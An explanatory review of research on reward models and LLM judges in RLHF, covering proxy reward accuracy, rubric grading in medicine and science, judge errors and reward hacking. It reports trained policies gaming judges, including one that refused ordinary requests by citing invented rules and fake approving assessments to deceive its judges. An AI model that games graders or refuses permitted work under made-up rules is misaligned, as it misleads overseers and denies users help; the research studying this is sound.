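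Razin and colleagues tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, treating the scores of a reward model called ArmoRM as the true reward. Five proxy reward models differed in how much of their training data came from the policy's own responses. A sixth ranked everything exactly as ArmoRM did but with compressed scores, and a seventh run used ArmoRM directly. Across the six proxies, the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The correlation was strongest, at 0.94, with the average of variance and accuracy. Because the researchers built one of the six proxies to be accurate but slow to improve the policy, the negative correlation is weak evidence about ordinary reward models. They also note that the relationship with accuracy can differ for other sets of reward models.

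Accuracy mattered more as training went on. Training on some proxies beat training directly on the ground truth for the first couple of passes, but in longer runs the gains from proxies levelled off sooner and could reverse. Accuracy on the policy's own responses also mattered. The proxy trained only on other models' responses correctly ranked 76% of pairs written by other models, but only 59% of pairs written by the policy. Proxies with this kind of gap trained poor policies and tended to cause reward hacking.

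These experiments used the RLOO algorithm, which compares each response's score with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The original form of GRPO does divide by it, which would reverse the result in the example above: quality would rise about 27% faster under the careful model. The division helps only if the small gaps between scores reflect quality and not the judge's error.

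### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) had people judge the final policies. The researchers had each of nine reward models score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, then used its preferences to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the trained policies. The best predictor of a policy's rating was its reward model's accuracy on a separate set of human preferences, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak spot. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings.

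The correlation of 0.77 comes from only nine reward models, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, at about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also found it by comparing many measures. Larger reward models did not reliably train better policies. The largest, with 340 billion parameters, trained the lowest-rated policy, which was about level with the untrained starting model. The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model was rated 31 points higher than the one trained with the 20-billion-parameter version.

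Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 in two ways. First, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses from a fixed model, and the benchmark scores predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87. Second, they used PPO to train policies against 17 reward models, beginning with a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Nine of the reward models shared the policy's lineage and training prompts, and their benchmark scores ranged from about 50 to 69. The policies trained against these nine all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7, and their order did not follow the benchmark scores. Across all 17, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.7 between benchmark score and policy average, but this falls to about 0.2 without one reward model that scored 6.1 on the benchmark.

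The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores in the PPO test were also the best of the 17 at picking from fixed responses, but the policies they trained averaged only 54.5 to 56.4. All three were built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rather than the policy's own lineage. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own base model. They report the best checkpoint from each set of PPO runs, so these averages would not show any decline after the turning point.

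Studies from 2026 also suggest that a more accurate reward model does not always train a better language model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with how much the policy improved, and that accuracy on the prompts used in training predicted improvement much better. *R-Align* (2026) describes two judges with similar benchmark scores, one of which trained a policy that collapsed. In one experiment by Raychev and colleagues, the most accurate checkpoint of a judge did not train the best policy. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the relationship between reward model accuracy and policy performance poorly understood. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, claims that its scores correlate much more strongly with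 the performance of trained policies than other benchmarks' scores do.

In robotics, by contrast, *RoboReward* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation between the accuracy of a learned reward and the performance of robots trained on it in simulation. It measured accuracy by the average error in the size of the reward, which reflects the spacing between scores as well as their order. It calculated this error on recordings of simulated robots, with the simulator supplying the true reward. Both choices bring the test closer to training than a general benchmark of chat responses.

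The comparison also depends on when the policies are measured. In Raychev and colleagues' story-writing runs, the policy trained with a judge they had trained for the task peaked higher than the one trained with an off-the-shelf judge, but by step 460 it had fallen 41 points behind.

### Errors among the best responses

Accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair equally. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that errors among the best responses cause most of the harm, because training moves the policy towards those responses. They start from the policy that best balances proxy reward against a KL penalty of strength β. Its probability for each response is the starting probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

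Put true quality on a scale from 0 to 1, with the starting model's responses spread evenly along it. Suppose the proxy puts some responses in the wrong order but also spreads its scores evenly from 0 to 1. The KL divergence then depends only on β, and the average quality is

∫ q(u) e^(u/β) du ÷ ∫ e^(u/β) du

where u is the proxy score and q(u) is the true quality of the responses with that score. Because the weight grows exponentially, high scores soon dominate. At β = 0.1, which corresponds to 1.3 nats, 63% of the policy's responses come from the top tenth of proxy scores.

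For example, one proxy might rank the better half of responses correctly and the worse half in reverse, while another does the opposite. Each misranks only the pairs that fall entirely within its reversed half, a quarter of the total, so both have an accuracy of 75%. The formula gives these average qualities:

| KL divergence (nats) | Perfect proxy | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
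| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 1.3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 3.6 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

If the proxy reverses the ranking of the worse half of responses, the policy ends up almost as good as with a perfect proxy. If it reverses the better half instead, quality rises, peaks and falls back to where it started, because the response with the highest proxy score is actually of average quality. Both proxies would get the same score on an accuracy benchmark.

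The formula describes a policy that has already reached its optimum, so it leaves out how long training takes. A reward model that distinguishes only among excellent responses would give a weak starting model's responses nearly equal scores, and Razin and colleagues' result implies that training would then be slow. The reward model needs to be accurate both on what the policy writes now and on what it will write later, and a fixed set of test responses may contain little of either.

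Excellent responses are rare in the starting model's output, so Zhang and colleagues took them from stronger models. They had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each prompt and refine it by looking for differences between two good responses. In the health experiments, training on the initial rubrics gave an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model a 21.7% win rate against a stronger version of itself. Refining the rubrics with one pair from a modest model raised this to 22.4%, one pair from a stronger model raised it to 26.5%, and four varied pairs from strong models raised it to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners. Zhang and colleagues chose this deliberately, following Gao and colleagues' design, but it means the win rates don't reflect any difference between GPT-4.1's judgments and those of human readers. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics from experts, the score rose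 less, from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the best ones.

### A reward model that produced large gains

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, got large improvements in chat from an ordinary reward model. Their method has the policy write out a plan before each response, as reasoning models do in mathematics. The reward model scores only the response. They first taught the policy the format with about 6,000 examples from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, and then trained it with GRPO on about 7,500 real user prompts. The reward model was the first version of Skywork, built on Llama-3.1-8B. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the scores were:

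| | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | Creative writing | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −7.0 | 32.1 | 5.1 | 55.0 | 75.6 |
| After the Gemini examples | 14.3 | 34.5 | 9.5 | 78.7 | 72.3 |
| After GRPO, with planning | 50.4 | 58.7 | 22.9 | 84.3 | 57.1 |
| After GRPO, without planning | 42.0 | 45.6 | 19.9 | 83.6 | 61.2 |

WildBench scores range from −100 to 100, and scores on the other benchmarks range from 0 to 100. Reinforcement learning produced most of the gain in chat, and planning added to it. In creative writing, the Gemini examples had already produced most of the improvement. The final 8-billion-parameter model scored above GPT-4o on every open-ended benchmark here except Arena-Hard. The method also worked on Qwen models, even though the reward model came from the Llama family. Training can therefore succeed despite the kind of mismatch in lineage that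 spoiled it for Malik and colleagues.

Language models graded the open-ended benchmarks, and no human readers compared the outputs. GPT-4o judged AlpacaEval 2, and GPT-4.1 judged Arena-Hard and creative writing. The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores are corrected for length or style, which matters because responses grew longer during training in at least one run. The trained model lost 15 points during reinforcement learning on IFEval, which tests simple instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this drop to the reward model, because a model of general preferences has trouble telling whether a response has followed such an instruction. The results show a large early gain in chat, but the runs lasted only 120 steps, too few to show whether the gain would last through longer training.

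They then compared reward models, this time starting from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with the same preparation:

| Reward model | Chat average | Creative writing | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 11.5 | 75.1 | 61.1 |
| ArmoRM | 14.8 | 63.3 | 54.6 |
| Skywork, first version | 35.4 | 80.9 | 61.7 |
| Skywork, second version | 39.0 | 80.4 | 47.7 |

Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that a strong reward model is essential, and the gap between ArmoRM and Skywork on chat is very large. They also say a strong reward model can maintain performance outside chat. But training with the second version of Skywork, which tops the RewardBench 2 ranking, lowered the policy's general-knowledge score by 13 points. The choice of prompts also mattered. With the first version of Skywork, replacing the chat prompts with a random sample from a broader collection lowered the chat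 average from 35.4 to 25.5.

Human voters ranked the same two families of reward model in the opposite order. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained with ArmoRM was rated 1189 and the policy trained with an earlier release of the first Skywork model was rated 1176, although the margins of error overlap slightly. The two studies used different training algorithms, and one had people pick the better response while the other used language models. Either difference could explain the reversal. Razin and colleagues also used ArmoRM, treating its scores as the truth.

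## Rubric grading in medicine and science, with weak and strong judges

A rubric lets developers see which criteria earned a response its reward, unlike a reward model's single score. Rubrics suit medicine and science because good answers in these fields contain facts that an expert can list in advance, even though a program can't reliably find them in free text.

### The promise of rubrics

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI turned such lists into a training reward in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). They gathered about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science, with reference answers. A stronger model (GPT-4o for medicine, o3-mini for science) used each question and its reference answer to write a rubric, with 7.5 criteria on average. The researchers then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

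In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted share:

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a listed mistake (a "pitfall") had a weight of 0.9. In a second version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark from 1 to 10.

The overall mark worked best. Compared with a judge that marked answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on the medical benchmark HealthBench and of 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

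A smaller experiment shows where the improvement came from. Gunjal and colleagues trained on some HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question and the response only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
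| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge only a reference answer produced about two-thirds of the best rubric's advantage over an unaided judge, and so did giving it a rubric written without a reference answer. Physicians' rubrics did no better than a model's when the model had a good answer to work from.

In the main HealthBench comparison, GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward and also graded the final test, so a policy that had learned to exploit its mistakes would have scored well on both. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is more trustworthy because that test has an answer key, but it is much smaller than the HealthBench gains.

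### What the weighted sum rewards

Suppose someone asks what to do about an ankle they twisted yesterday, and the rubric has four criteria with Gunjal and colleagues' weights:

- Says to get an X-ray if they can't take a few steps on it (essential, 1.0)
- Recommends resting it (important, 0.7)
- Explains how to ice it safely (important, 0.7)
- Advises seeing a doctor if it doesn't improve (optional, 0.3)

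The weights add up to 2.7. Four possible answers would score as follows:

| Answer | Weight earned | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rest and ice | 1.4 | 0.52 |
| Rest, ice and when to get an X-ray | 2.4 | 0.89 |
| The same, plus "see a doctor if it doesn't improve" | 2.7 | 1.00 |
| The same, plus "antibiotics will bring the swelling down" | 2.7 | 1.00 |

The disclaimer earns reward. The false claim about antibiotics doesn't reduce the reward, because no criterion forbids it. If these four answers formed one GRPO group, the average reward would be 0.85, and the answer with the false claim would be reinforced four times as strongly as the second answer, which is accurate and covers everything essential.

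A fifth criterion, that the answer contains no medical errors, would help if the judge noticed the error. With a weight of 0.9, it would cut the last answer's reward to 0.75. But Gunjal and colleagues found that removing all the pitfall criteria left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggest that a model writing a rubric has trouble foreseeing which mistakes a policy will make. Some of their pitfall criteria also penalise omissions. One sample deducts a point if the answer does not mention the risk of correcting a patient's blood acidity too fast, which has the same effect as rewarding the answer for mentioning it.

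*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured these incentives by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how a weighted-sum reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Recommending a risky and unnecessary test added 0.3, and deleting the most important piece of advice lowered the reward by 0.9. Paraphrasing an answer changed the reward by about a point, so the last two effects are too small to distinguish from noise.

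### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), also from Scale AI, tested how much of the gain from rubric training remains when a better judge grades the answers. It shares three authors with *Rubrics as Rewards*. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts, with rubrics from a public collection called RubricHub. They ran the training twice in each field, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that is more accurate but costs much more to run. The other training settings were the same in all four runs.

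For a reference score, Mahmoud and colleagues had three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) grade the same responses on the same rubrics. Any gap between the training reward and this panel's score therefore comes from the judge. Before training began, they compared each judge's verdicts on the starting model's answers with the panel's majority vote:

| Judge | Field | Agreement | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
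|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

Both judges erred more often by accepting. This is the more dangerous direction, because training reinforces whatever wins undeserved credit.

The panel is an imperfect reference. Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with pass-or-fail labels from medical and science experts, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure out of 100 that gives passes and failures equal weight. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, about as well as human experts agree with one another on similar tasks. But GPT-OSS-120B also scored just over 80, and GPT-4o-mini was four to six points behind it. Each panel member matched the majority of the other two on 95 to 97% of criteria, so the three may share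 errors that a human would catch. The experts had labelled answers from GPT-4 models, and nobody checked the panel against people on answers from a policy trained for hundreds of steps on a judge's scores.

### How often new credit is undeserved

A rising reward can mix real improvement with credit that the judge should have refused. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at what the policy had just learned. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge now accepted but had rejected at the previous checkpoint, and calculated an exploitation rate:

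exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

For example, if the judge starts to credit criteria worth 10 points and the panel unanimously rejects criteria worth 4 of those points, the rate is 40%. The numerator excludes any criterion that even one panel member accepts, so the measure probably understates the problem.

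| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of new credit went to criteria that the whole panel said the answers did not meet. This exploitation rate was already 39% at the first measurement, far above the 10.3% of verdicts that the judge had wrongly accepted before training. The two figures have different denominators because the exploitation rate excludes every criterion whose verdict stayed the same.

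Part of the rise may reflect slower learning. A policy that has stopped improving still words its answers differently at each checkpoint, which flips some of the judge's verdicts. As real improvements become rarer, a lenient judge's mistakes account for a larger share of these flips. Slower learning can't explain all of the rise, because the weak judge's reward kept climbing until the end of training, or very near it, while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and had slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The extra training mostly added undeserved reward, and quality as the panel measured it fell only slightly.

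Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The researchers trained only once in each setting, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between identical runs. But the same pattern appeared at three model sizes and in both fields, so it is unlikely to be a fluke.

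### The HealthBench curves

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader:

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 150 | 0.275 | 0.285 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the policy had lost about a fifth of its gain. (The paper reports a quarter, but its own scores give 19%.) With the strong judge, the score rose until step 350 and then stayed about level. HealthBench supplied its own rubrics and grader, so its scores are better evidence of a real decline than the panel's score alone. The weak judge's final policy still scored well above the starting model.

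Answer length complicates the gains. HealthBench answers from the strong-judge run grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters on average, and HealthBench tends to give longer answers more points. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, sets out a correction:

adjusted score = score − c × (length in characters − 2,000)

The constant c is 0.0000294 for HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, and 0.0000784 for HealthBench Hard. With these constants, correcting for the extra 1,377 characters would lower the score by 0.040 or 0.108. That would remove between two-fifths and all of the policy's 0.096 gain in the same evaluation. This is only a rough check, because neither constant was fitted to the sample that Mahmoud and colleagues used, and some longer answers deserve their extra points. Still, much of the apparent improvement in medical advice on this benchmark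 could come from writing more.

### Three kinds of grading error

To find out how the judges went wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 cases of undeserved credit from the four runs. GPT-5.4 read the explanations that the training judge and the panel had given and described in one sentence why the judge had failed. A smaller model then sorted these descriptions into groups. In the ankle example, the errors would look like this:

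- **Partly met criteria (36.0%).** The criterion requires both rest and ice, the answer recommends only rest, and the judge gives full credit.
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The criterion requires an explanation of why ice helps. The answer only says to use it, and the judge fills in the reason.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The criterion concerns when to get an X-ray. The answer says to see a doctor about severe pain, and the judge counts that as the same advice.

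The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly identical for both judges and barely changed during training. The policy seems to have exploited the same kinds of error more and more often without finding new ones. The grading instructions already told both judges to reject a criterion if the answer missed any part of it, so clearer instructions may not be enough to prevent these errors.

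Stronger judges also make mistakes on hard cases. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on judge errors, 18 judges scored between 56% and 85% on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items, where guessing would give 50%.

### Better by the rubric, worse without it

Even a judge that applied every criterion perfectly could reward worse answers, because the rubric may leave out something that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this in the medical run with the strong judge. The panel of three models compared the trained policy's answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

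When they judged without the rubric, the panel members also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7:

| Dimension | Starting model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

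A stronger training judge reduced the damage but did not remove it. By one set of ratings, the overall score in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. The trained policy came closest to matching its starting model in the science run with the strong judge, but it still won only 37.6% of comparisons with that model.

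The instructions for judging without a rubric disadvantaged long answers. Two of the five specific dimensions, conciseness and relevance, penalise padding. The scale for factual correctness counts errors, so an answer that makes twice as many claims at the same accuracy gets a lower mark. The judges also had to rank a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate answer. This standard is defensible for medical advice, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not ask patients or doctors whether they agreed with the verdicts. The preference for the starting model was also much weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the answers had grown less. By majority vote, the panel favoured the starting model in 57% of the HealthBench comparisons that had a clear winner both with and without the rubric.

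### What the rubrics left out

The make-up of the rubrics may explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria by what they check. Criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight. Most of these concern facts, and the rest concern safety disclaimers, style and formatting. Criteria that require the answer to have no errors or other faults carried only 8.6%. Listing every way an answer could mislead someone is much harder than listing what a good answer should include.

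During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which are very easy to add, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Mahmoud and colleagues then followed individual prompts across checkpoints. Answers that met more of the presence criteria tended to make more factual claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false ones (0.20). The share of claims that were false showed no relationship with the number of these criteria met. The trained policy therefore seems to make more mistakes mainly because it says more, but those mistakes are no less harmful to a patient who acts on them.

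These are correlations. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on a rubric with more penalties to see whether the answers improved. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs controlled experiments on judge error by planting known biases in the judge, but a criterion missing from the rubric is a different problem from judge error.

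### Is the weighted sum to blame?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used three training runs per setting to test another explanation, that the criteria were adequate but adding up their weights caused the trouble. With a summed score, a policy can make up for a missed emergency with several pieces of easy advice. The reference score came from HealthBench's consensus criteria, which physicians wrote and which were not used in training. One of them is that an emergency referral should be clear and not buried in text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied these criteria and agreed with individual physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (F1 of 0.62 against 0.65).

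They trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and varied one thing at a time. Coverage in this table is the score on HealthBench's ordinary rubrics, which resemble the training reward:

| Training reward | Coverage | Physicians' consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with a lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only for a complete group | 33.8 | 34.9 |
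| Same criteria, one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Training on the weighted sum improved coverage but cut the score on the physicians' criteria by more than half. Asked about a baby with a fever, one trained policy wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Making answers 42% shorter barely helped, so length alone does not explain the decline. Changing only how the criteria were combined into a reward recovered between a third and two-fifths of the lost score. This may also explain why an overall mark worked best for Gunjal and colleagues.

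Most of the loss remained, however. The paper's own method, which groups the criteria and adds faults that cancel a whole group's credit, reached 36.8, no better than the overall mark and still far below the starting model. The researchers found that unrequested material still earned credit. Missing penalties could therefore explain some of the loss that the weighted sum does not. Other proposals change the rubric during training, by leaving out criteria at random (*Rubric Dropout* (2026)) or revising them (*MetaRubric* (2026)).

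In a separate set of runs with the weighted sum, the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps and ended at 23.8 after 300. On this measure, there was no long period of improvement before the decline, and a developer would have done best not to train the model at all.

The results from medicine may not generalise to other subjects. In writing, training on the weighted sum raised the held-out score by 16 points, and two judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained policy. In science, the same judges disagreed. Among pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the starting model in 1.2% and GPT-5.6-luna in 90.3%. Removing the rubric therefore doesn't guarantee a reliable reference score, because the result can depend on the choice of judge. In medicine, both judges preferred the starting model, but at very different rates (65.7% and 93.6%).

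### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalisation gap, which needs the rubric but no outside judge. It relies on the fact that the policy writes much better answers by the rubric's standards when it can see the rubric. Before any training, the panel scored the medical model's answers at 0.75 when it had the criteria in front of it and 0.25 when it didn't. Training should teach the policy to write the better kind of answer unprompted, and the gap measures how far it has got:

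1. The policy writes ten answers to each of 300 test prompts with the rubric in view.
2. The same policy calculates how probable each token of those answers is with the rubric in view, and again with the question alone.
3. The gap is the average of log(probability without the rubric) minus log(probability with it).

The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the rubric makes less difference. At a gap of −0.3, a typical token is about 1.35 times as probable with the rubric as without it, and at −0.1 it is about 1.1 times as probable. The negative of the gap estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it.

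With the weak judge, the gap moved towards zero until the middle of training, then stalled or widened again. With the strong judge, it kept closing until the final checkpoint. Within each run, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Any two measures that rise for most of a run will correlate strongly, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the training reward peaked at or near the end. In the weak-judge medical runs at three model sizes, stopping at the smallest gap would have left the panel's score at most 0.13% below its peak, compared with 0.45 to 1.81% below when stopping at the highest training reward.

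Mahmoud and colleagues also checked two ways the gap could be misleading. The panel's scores for answers written with the rubric in view stayed high throughout, so a decline in those answers probably doesn't explain why the gap closed. Longer answers probably don't explain it either, because answers grew most under the weak judge, where the gap stopped closing.

The gap measures only how closely the policy's ordinary answers resemble the ones it writes to satisfy the rubric. It can show that the policy is no longer learning to follow the rubric from a weak judge, but it can't reveal faults the rubric omits. In both strong-judge runs, the gap was still closing at the last checkpoints, so a developer watching it would have kept training a policy that the panel rated below the starting model when judging without the rubric.

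## Judges that reason before they score

GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger of the two training judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Such judges have raised hopes for training on non-verifiable objectives. They can check an answer part by part before scoring it, and a developer who wants better supervision could have the judge reason for longer. Developers can also train such a judge with reinforcement learning, because a program can compare its scores with trusted ones.

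Tests on fixed responses give this hope some support. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama-3-70B accepted worthless answers, such as a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. But these models differ in much more than reasoning, and a judge that resists crude tricks may still fail against a policy that has had hundreds of training steps to find subtler ones.

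### A reference judge that also reasons

Liu, Yu and colleagues, from Meta and Yale University, put reasoning judges into the training loop in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They followed Gao and colleagues' design, with GPT-OSS-120B supplying the reference score:

1. GPT-OSS-120B, set to reason at length, scored responses from a range of models from 0 to 9. This gave about 164,000 training examples.
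2. Qwen3 models learned to reproduce the scores. The non-reasoning judges (1.7 to 14 billion parameters) learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges (1.7 to 8 billion) first learned to imitate the reference's written reasoning as well as its scores, which is called distillation, and then practised with reinforcement learning.
3. The judges supplied the reward for GRPO training of three small policies: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The runs lasted up to 1,200 steps.
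4. GPT-OSS-120B scored each policy's answers to 1,000 new prompts at intervals during training.

In the second step, the reward for a judge was

reward = 1 − (judge's score − reference score)² ÷ 81

so an error of one point cost about 0.01 and an error of nine points cost the whole reward. This stage mostly fixed formatting. Before it, 5 to 10% of the reasoning judges' outputs were unusable, and afterwards fewer than 1% were.

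When training the policies, Liu and colleagues used as the reward the average of the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each. If the judge split its probability equally between 7 and 8, the reward would be 7.5. These averages distinguish between responses more finely than whole-number scores do.

Reasoning judges take a lot of compute to run because they write out their reasoning for every response the policy produces. In these experiments, the judge and the policy each needed 32 GPUs, and a full run took about 120 hours.

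### The first result

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. The training judge's score climbed, in most runs to the maximum of 9, while the reference score peaked and then fell. Larger judges generally raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it.

Two common remedies also failed. Liu and colleagues gave the 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric for each prompt, written by GPT-OSS-120B, but the policies still hacked the judge. The KL penalties mentioned earlier, with strengths from 0.001 to 0.1, didn't help either.

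With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the reference score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. By the definition that Gao and colleagues' design relies on, these runs showed no overoptimisation. Policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge, which has 1.7 billion parameters, peaked higher than those trained with a non-reasoning judge of the same size, but then they declined too.

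### What the policy had learned to write

Liu and colleagues then read about a hundred of the answers. After 1,100 steps with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the Llama policy had largely stopped doing what users asked. It consistently refused the request, claiming that the platform's rules forbade it, and made the answer look as though it had ended there. It then added what looked like an independent assessment approving the refusal, along with an invented rule that banned exactly what the user had requested.

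One user asked for a short essay on the habits of successful people and received a refusal. In its written reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B accepted that the rules prohibited such essays and judged the refusal correct. It then scored the refusal 9 out of 9.

The researchers had already instructed the judge to treat any answer crafted to win a high score as very poor, because they had seen policies try to manipulate judges in earlier trials. They then rewrote the instructions several times to target this particular pattern, but GPT-OSS-120B still failed to detect it.

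By the end, at least, the rising reference score was therefore measuring how well the policy deceived both judges. Some of the slow early rise may have been real improvement, but the study has no human ratings of the policies at different stages, so it can't show how much the answers improved before deception became the main cause of the rise. Someone should have read the outputs when the score suddenly began to rise faster, and a count of refusals would probably have exposed the problem.

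### Deceiving a benchmark's judge

The same Llama policy also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, which has its own prompts and uses a judge, GPT-4.1 in these tests, to compare each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. On the creative-writing part, the policy scored 89.6%, slightly above DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. So a policy that had learned to fool a 4-billion-parameter judge also fooled a commercial model that used a different grading procedure.

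Liu and colleagues trained another Llama policy with an 8-billion reasoning judge that compared two responses at a time. Each response earned the share of the other responses in its group that it beat. A group of eight contains 28 pairs, and training took about six times as long as with a judge that scored responses singly. The result was even more successful on the benchmark:

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
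|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama policy, trained with pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama policy, trained with single-score reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |

These scores include Arena-Hard's correction for style. Without it, the pairwise policy scored 99.2 and 97.2, above every other model in the comparison. A correction for style evidently doesn't protect a benchmark against answers that manipulate its judge.

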